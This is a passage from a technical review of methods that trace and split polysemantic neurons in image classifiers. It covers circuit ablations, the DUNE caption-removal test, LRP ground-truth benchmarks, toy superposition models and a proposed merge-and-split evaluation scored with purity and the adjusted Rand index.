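In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi build circuits in image classifiers by changing hidden neurons. They start with the neurons that respond unusually strongly to a photograph. They set one of these to zero and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They connect two neurons if the fall is large and enough of the same images excite both. Repeating this from layer to layer gives a circuit for each starting neuron. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

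The researchers tested the circuits by switching off all their neurons and measuring the average class score, or logit, over 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared this with switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Unchanged | Circuits removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
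| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter, especially in the ResNets. But the comparison with random neurons favors the circuits, because the method starts from strongly active neurons. Many of the random neurons were probably almost inactive on the photograph, so removing them could not have had much effect. A stricter control would remove equally active neurons outside the circuits.

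Kwon and colleagues also removed individual connections in the last block of ResNet-50, starting with those they had ranked highest. Performance fell quickly, but slightly faster when they ranked connections by activation times gradient, an existing method. This suggests that gradient-based tracing can find important connections between hidden neurons about as well as direct intervention.

Neither test shows that a circuit carries one concept, because both measure effects on the network's classification. One example comes closer, in which ResNet-50 mistook a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in a circuit related to black objects. The two circuits evidently have different effects, but this is a single photograph, and the researchers chose the most influential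 circuits.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several of their circuits, particularly when the threshold for a connection is strict. A splitting method based on such circuits would then divide that concept.

### Removing one concept from a caption

DUNE provides the most direct published test of changing split features. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes and answers questions about images, and tried to make it leave one object out of a caption. They chose 80 photographs for each of 37 kinds of object, which gave 2,960 image-concept pairs. They dropped five pairs because the original caption did not mention the object.

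For a photograph of a cake, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model whether there is a cake in the image.
2. Score each DUNE subunit by gradient times activation for the difference between "Yes" and "No".
3. Take the smallest set of subunits that accounts for a chosen share of the total positive score.
4. Set their activations to zero, or to a positive or negative multiple of their maximum, and generate a new caption.

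Target removal is the share of new captions that no longer mention the object, according to another language model. Retention is the share of the other listed objects from the original caption that the new caption still mentions. At several levels of target removal, retention was higher with DUNE than with the original neurons or any of the four best sparse autoencoders from the main image test.

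Bağcı and colleagues multiply the two rates, so a score of 100 would mean perfect removal and perfect retention. The best score was 38.89. If the two rates were equal, both would be about 62%. An intervention that made the model drop every object with the same probability *p*, whether or not it was the target, would score 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is never more than 25. DUNE's intervention is therefore clearly selective, but it falls far short of always removing the target and keeping everything else.

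The retention score misses some side effects. After one intervention to remove a dog, the caption described a bird instead. This counts as a successful removal and does not lower the retention score, since the bird was not in the original caption. Removing a car also removed the intersection, which is not among the listed objects. In another example, a pizza became a flatbread, which is arguably what should happen if the model loses only the concept "pizza".

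The test also provides only limited evidence about the splits. The best result came from switching off every subunit in the layer that had a positive score. At any one position in the image, all of a neuron's subunits have the same gradient, because the network uses only their sum. If that gradient is positive for the dog-and-maze neuron on a dog image, the dog subunit (4.85) and the maze subunit (0.60) both have positive scores, and switching off both is the same as switching off the whole neuron.

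DUNE can do better than the original neurons in this setting only if some of a neuron's subunits have opposite signs, or if their scores differ because they are active at different positions. Subunits made by dividing a neuron randomly could also have both properties. The comparison doesn't include random subunits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from grouping the weights by concept rather than from having more parts to switch off.

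### Removing one cluster's causes

A more direct test would be to remove the upstream units responsible for cluster A of a polysemantic neuron and check that the neuron's activation falls for images of concept A but not for images of concept B. None of the experiments above does this. Kwon and colleagues do measure how much a later neuron's activation falls, but they don't compare the fall between that neuron's concepts. The patch-swap test of the Polysemanticity Index changes the image instead of the earlier neurons.

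For the dog-and-maze neuron, the test would give these results:

| Inputs removed | Activation on dog | Activation on maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 5.15 |
| Fur and snout | 0.85 | 4.95 |
| Corner and parallel lines | 5.10 | 0.70 |
| Fur and corner | 2.45 | 2.25 |

Removing either correct group nearly eliminates one response and leaves the other almost intact. The last row shows the useless split from earlier. That split also reconstructs the neuron exactly, but it fails this test because both responses fall by more than half.

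When the removed units are in the layer directly below, the result can be found by adding up contributions that PURE and DUNE have already computed, so no new experiment is necessary. DUNE does something similar to set ρ, but it uses the same examples that formed the clusters.

The closest published result comes from the 2025 method for splitting channels. Each new channel lacks the connections that mainly serve the other class. On average, the new channels kept their response to their own class and lost their response to the other, as the central hypothesis predicts. But Hesse and colleagues had selected channels whose two classes already had different causes, so the result shows only that some channels can be split cleanly, not how many.

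A convincing version would use polysemantic neurons that were not selected for having different causes. It would form the clusters on one set of images and measure the effect of removal on another set in which people had labelled the concepts. As controls, it would also separately remove other units that contribute equally to concept A and units chosen by clustering the lower layer's activations without the weights.

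Labels matter because a split can pass the test and still be wrong. Splitting the earlier neuron, which has separate inputs for dogs' faces and flanks, would pass because removing the face input leaves the response to side views intact. With labels, a researcher would see that removing one supposed concept eliminated only some of the neuron's responses to dogs.

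## Tests where the right answer is known

Hesse and colleagues evaluated the 2025 splitting method using ImageNet's class labels, the easiest labels to get because every photograph has one. Researchers have tested related tools more strictly, checking LRP heatmaps on synthetic images where they knew which object mattered, and sparse autoencoders on networks whose features they had planted. No published test appears to have used a tracing method to split a neuron whose correct parts the researchers already knew.

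### Class labels

Hesse and colleagues built their new channels from ImageNet's training images and measured them on its validation images. They divided each new channel's activation by the original channel's activation, then averaged the results over all the channels that met their definition of polysemantic:

| Images shown | Channel for class A | Channel for class B | Third channel (subtracted) |
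|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Class B | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the two negative figures. The table is more likely to be right, because the first two channels minus the third should equal 100%. The table's rows give 105% and 104%, while the swapped figures would give 93% and 116%.

Splitting channel #1660, which responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, gives the same result. One new channel responds to clocks about as strongly as the original did and hardly at all to cauliflowers, while the other does the reverse. The feature visualization for the clock channel still contains faint cauliflower patterns, possibly because the two new channels share some connections.

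These scores follow partly from the method's design, because the same two classes determine which channels qualify, which connections each new channel loses, and how well the split scores. On the training images, the result can be calculated almost entirely without an experiment. In the five-input example, adding up the relevance scores of the connections the dog channel kept shows that it retains 5.10 of the original 5.45 on the dog image (94%) and 0.70 of 5.15 on the maze image (14%). The validation images show that the averages carry over to new photographs of the same classes, but this is to be expected, since each average covers a whole class of training images.

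A wrong split could also get a perfect score. This could happen with the earlier dog neuron, which has separate inputs for faces and flanks, if the photographs in one class show a breed from the front and those in another show a different breed from the side. The neuron would then count as polysemantic, and each new channel would score 100% on its own class and 0% on the other, although the original neuron responded to a single concept. Comparing class names in WordNet makes this mistake less likely, but the mistake would not show up in the activation scores.

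The test also doesn't cover concepts outside the two classes. Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron has a sixth input that responds only to radiators, with a weight of 1 and an activation of 4. Its relevance is zero for both dogs and mazes, so the removal rule leaves its connection in all three new channels. On a radiator, each channel has an activation of 4, and their total is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which exactly matches the original neuron. But the "dog" channel now also responds to radiators. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the third channel may not need an explanation because its activation is close to zero. However, they measured it only on the two classes used for the split, where a channel that responds to radiators would also be close to zero.

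### Synthetic images with a known target

A photograph's class label does not show which part of the picture the network used. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, avoided this problem by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. They trained a network to answer questions about the scenes, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object is relevant to a question like this, so a good heatmap should highlight only that object.

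Each heatmap received two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the target object. If the object covers k pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the k most relevant pixels that lie on it. The tests also included harder questions that involve several objects, and the scores for these count only the objects that the question singles out. The table shows the average scores.

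| Method | Simple: mass | Simple: rank | Harder: mass | Harder: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| LRP, positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

LRP clearly did best on this benchmark, but the researchers chose each method's settings by how well they scored on the simple questions. The settings mattered a great deal. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the image with a blank one, and using a black image instead of a grey one reduced both of its scores to 0.27. Someone explaining an ordinary network doesn't have known answers to choose settings by. LRP stayed ahead on the harder questions, which is reassuring because nobody adjusted the settings again for them, although the scenes were the same.

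The mass scores also look higher than they would with a plain sum of relevance, because the best-scoring settings squared the relevance values first. Squaring favours the strongest pixels. If a heatmap gave 3 to a pixel on the object and 1 to a pixel elsewhere, its mass accuracy would be 0.75 without squaring and 0.90 with it.

The best LRP version used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer. Sixt and colleagues found that this kind of pass is nearly independent of the later layers. Arras and colleagues' network had only 12 layers, and they suggest that this problem may matter mainly in very deep networks. The two results may also be compatible because the later layers can still brighten or darken whole regions of a heatmap, which is enough to pick out the right object here. The benchmark doesn't test whether the details within the object are right.

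The epsilon rule did very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer. With their small ε of 0.001, the rule is almost the same as the basic rule, so it is also close to the gradient times activation that PURE uses. This result is evidence against using PURE's formula to trace a whole upstream circuit, but not against using it over a single layer.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) tested how well explanations rank the parts of an object by importance. They rendered 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. They could then remove one part, run the picture through the classifier again, and see how far the score for the correct species fell. Removing parts from ordinary photographs produces pictures unlike any the classifier has seen. To avoid this problem, they included birds with missing parts in the training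 set.

One of their scores compares these falls with the importance a heatmap gives each part. It is 0.5 + *r*/2, where *r* is the average rank correlation, so a random ranking of the parts would score about 0.5. The researchers did not test standard LRP on convolutional networks. An LRP variant designed for vision transformers scored 0.74, a correlation of 0.48. On the same transformer, RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, scored 0.79. On ResNet-50, gradient times input scored 0.54, a correlation of only 0.08.

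Another score measures whether a heatmap depends on the class it explains. The researchers chose two wrong species that each shared two different parts with the bird in the picture, and checked whether the heatmap for each species gave more relevance to its own two parts. Two identical heatmaps would score 0. The LRP variant scored 0.95, so its heatmaps do change with the class. Its average over the main scores was 0.86, among the highest of the 24 combinations of network and method.

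The correct answers in this test are only approximate. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing just one of them changes little, so both will seem unimportant. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth acknowledge that measuring one part at a time assumes, as a simplification, that the parts act separately.

Neither benchmark tests splitting. A heatmap attributes the network's output to pixels, while a relevance vector attributes one hidden neuron's activation to the neurons below it. If one lower neuron detects both dogs and mazes, the heatmap can correctly highlight the dog in one picture and the maze in another, even though the relevance vectors are identical. A method with noisy heatmaps may also still work well over one layer.

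### Planted features and known programs

Toy models of superposition are closer to a proper test of splitting, because the researcher chooses the features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and then rebuild them. Each feature was zero 90% of the time and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1.

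They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations. For each true feature, they found the neuron and the autoencoder feature whose activations correlated most with it. At all three sizes, the autoencoder's features matched the true ones better on average than the neurons did. But the researchers gave the autoencoder exactly 64 features, the correct number, which is an advantage it would not have on a real network.

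Longon and colleagues also calculate how much a perfect split could improve such a score. If a neuron sums *n* independent features of equal strength, its correlation with each is 1/√*n*. For three features this is about 0.58, and splitting the neuron correctly would raise it to 1. A researcher could compare autoencoder features with the true features in the same way, which would put both methods on one scale.

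These toy models would need changes before they could test a tracing method. The layer below the neurons is the list of true features, so each entry of a relevance vector would already stand for one feature. That makes it much easier to work out which lower neurons belong to which concept. A fairer version would put at least one trained layer between the true features and the neurons.

The features would also need to occur together less often. Suppose a neuron adds up two of the 64 features. Both would be active in about 1% of the roughly 10 million inputs that Longon and colleagues generated, or about 100,000. The neuron's activation can reach almost 2 on these inputs but never exceeds 1 on the rest. PURE's top 100 reference inputs would therefore all contain both features, so it would have no examples of either one alone. DUNE's larger sample would help only if it reached well beyond those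 100,000. Lipsticks and boars don't cause this problem because they hardly ever appear in the same photograph. How often the features coincide would largely determine the result of a planted test, so the researcher should vary it and report the scores at each level.

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that executes it, so the role of every part is known in advance. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to follow specified circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. Both are useful for checking whether a method finds the right components. Testing whether a method splits neurons correctly would take more work, because the known circuits mainly specify what each component does, not which concepts share a neuron. Tracr also tends to keep a program's variables separate, so researchers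 would have to compress the model to make its neurons polysemantic.

No published test of PURE, the 2025 method, DUNE or CircuitLens appears to use any of these settings. The comparison with known arithmetic neurons described earlier tested whether attribution finds important neurons, not whether it can split one. Dreyer and colleagues listed controlled settings and human feedback as future work in 2024. Human feedback also seems to be missing, since Bağcı and colleagues used models as judges.

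### Merging two neurons and splitting them again

A simple test would start with two neurons in the same layer of a trained network, each responding to one concept. The researcher would add together the two neurons' incoming weights, and likewise their biases, to make a single merged neuron, then apply a splitting method to it. PURE and DUNE form their clusters from the neuron itself and the layer below, so the merged neuron needs no outgoing connections and the rest of the network can stay unchanged.

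The dog-and-maze neuron could be the result of such a merge. Suppose that the original dog neuron had weights of 1.0 for fur, 0.8 for snout and 0.4 for contrast, and the maze neuron had 0.9 for corner, 0.7 for parallel lines and 0.1 for contrast. Adding them gives the weights in the five-input example. The table compares the original neurons with the subunits that DUNE would produce:

| | Dog image | Maze image |
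|---|---|---|
| Original dog neuron | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| DUNE's dog subunit | 4.85 | 0.45 |
| Original maze neuron | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| DUNE's maze subunit | 0.60 | 4.70 |

DUNE comes close but splits the contrast weight equally, into 0.25 and 0.25, when the correct shares are 0.4 and 0.1. No method could work out those shares from the merged neuron alone, since many pairs of weights add up to 0.5. A better test would therefore compare the activations of subunits and original neurons over many images rather than require identical weights.

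The researcher has to merge the neurons before the ReLU, because adding their outputs afterwards would make tracing too easy. On a dog image where the maze neuron was inactive, no gradient would flow back through it, so the relevance vector would contain only the dog neuron's inputs. The two concepts would then be easier to separate even if the original neurons used the same inputs in different proportions.

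The two neurons should also have similar ranges of activation, so that both concepts appear among the reference inputs. Pairs with unequal ranges would be worth testing separately.

Scoring the clusters requires a label for each reference input. The original neurons supply one, since the researcher can check which of them contributed more to the merged activation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 reference inputs are dogs and 40 are mazes, and that a method sorts them as follows:

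| | Dogs | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 55 | 3 |
| Cluster 2 | 5 | 37 |

The simplest score is purity, the share of inputs that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. Here it is (55 + 37)/100 = 92%. Putting every input in one cluster would already give 60%, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds.

The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance by looking at pairs of inputs. There are 4,950 ways to choose two inputs from 100. In 2,550 of these pairs, both inputs show the same concept, and in 2,514 both are in the same cluster. The number of pairs for which both are true is

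1,485 + 3 + 10 + 666 = 2,164

where each term counts the pairs within one cell of the table. If the method had assigned inputs at random to clusters of these sizes, the expected number would be 2,550 × 2,514 / 4,950, or about 1,295. The index treats the average of 2,550 and 2,514, which is 2,532, as the maximum. The score is how far the method got from the chance level to the maximum:

(2,164 − 1,295) / (2,532 − 1,295) ≈ 0.70

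A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score about 0. If each cluster had contained 30 dogs and 20 mazes, the score would have been −0.01.

Unlike the coherence scores for DUNE, the index also penalizes splitting too finely. Suppose another method puts all 40 mazes in one cluster but divides the dogs into 30 front views and 30 side views. Its purity is 100%, because no cluster mixes concepts, but its adjusted Rand index is only 0.64, lower than that of the method that put eight inputs in the wrong cluster. Whether this is the right penalty depends on what the clusters are for.

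The experiment should merge many pairs of neurons, since one pair would prove little. Some pairs should have similar relevance vectors, to test how much overlap a method can tolerate. The experiment should also include unmerged neurons and merges of two neurons that both respond to dogs, since a good method should not split either kind.

The same reference inputs would also work for the missing control, which is clustering without the weights. Comparing the two adjusted Rand indices wouldn't require CLIP or a language model to decide which pictures belong together.

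### Why a merged neuron may be too easy

Two neurons chosen from a trained network will often have quite different incoming weights, because training has already given them separate functions. A neuron that became polysemantic during training may instead combine concepts because they share causes. The layer below could also make a merged neuron easier to split. That layer fed two neurons that could tell dogs from mazes, so it must have kept the concepts at least partly separate, whereas the inputs to a naturally polysemantic neuron may already mix them.

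For such a test, a researcher would look for two neurons with clear, unrelated concepts and roughly equal strength. Real polysemantic neurons can have one dominant concept and several weak ones, and it may be unclear whether the concepts are unrelated. The original neurons might also respond to more concepts than they appear to. If the "dog" neuron also responded to radiators, the test would penalize a method that correctly found a radiator cluster.

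Merging can also create problems that training would probably avoid. Suppose fur has a weight of +1.0 in the dog neuron and −0.8 in the maze neuron. The merged weight is 0.2, so a fur activation of 3 contributes 0.6 instead of 3, and much of the evidence for the dog disappears. DUNE cannot restore the original weights, because it keeps each subunit's weight between zero and the merged weight. A low score on such a pair might come more from how the researcher made the neuron than from a weakness in the method.

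A more realistic test would let polysemanticity develop during training but still have a known right answer. The FunnyBirds images would suit this well. A researcher could train a classifier on them with one layer too narrow to give every type of bird part its own neuron. If a neuron in that layer responded to one type of beak and one type of tail, removing the beak from a picture would show whether it had caused the response. Repeating this for every part would let the researcher label each reference input with what caused the neuron to respond.

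The birds have 4 types of beak and 9 types of tail, so a given combination of beak and tail should occur in only one or two of the 50 species. Most reference inputs would then have a single correct label, and the adjusted Rand index would work as before. The parts are still much simpler than the contents of a photograph, but the network's training would have determined which of them share a neuron.
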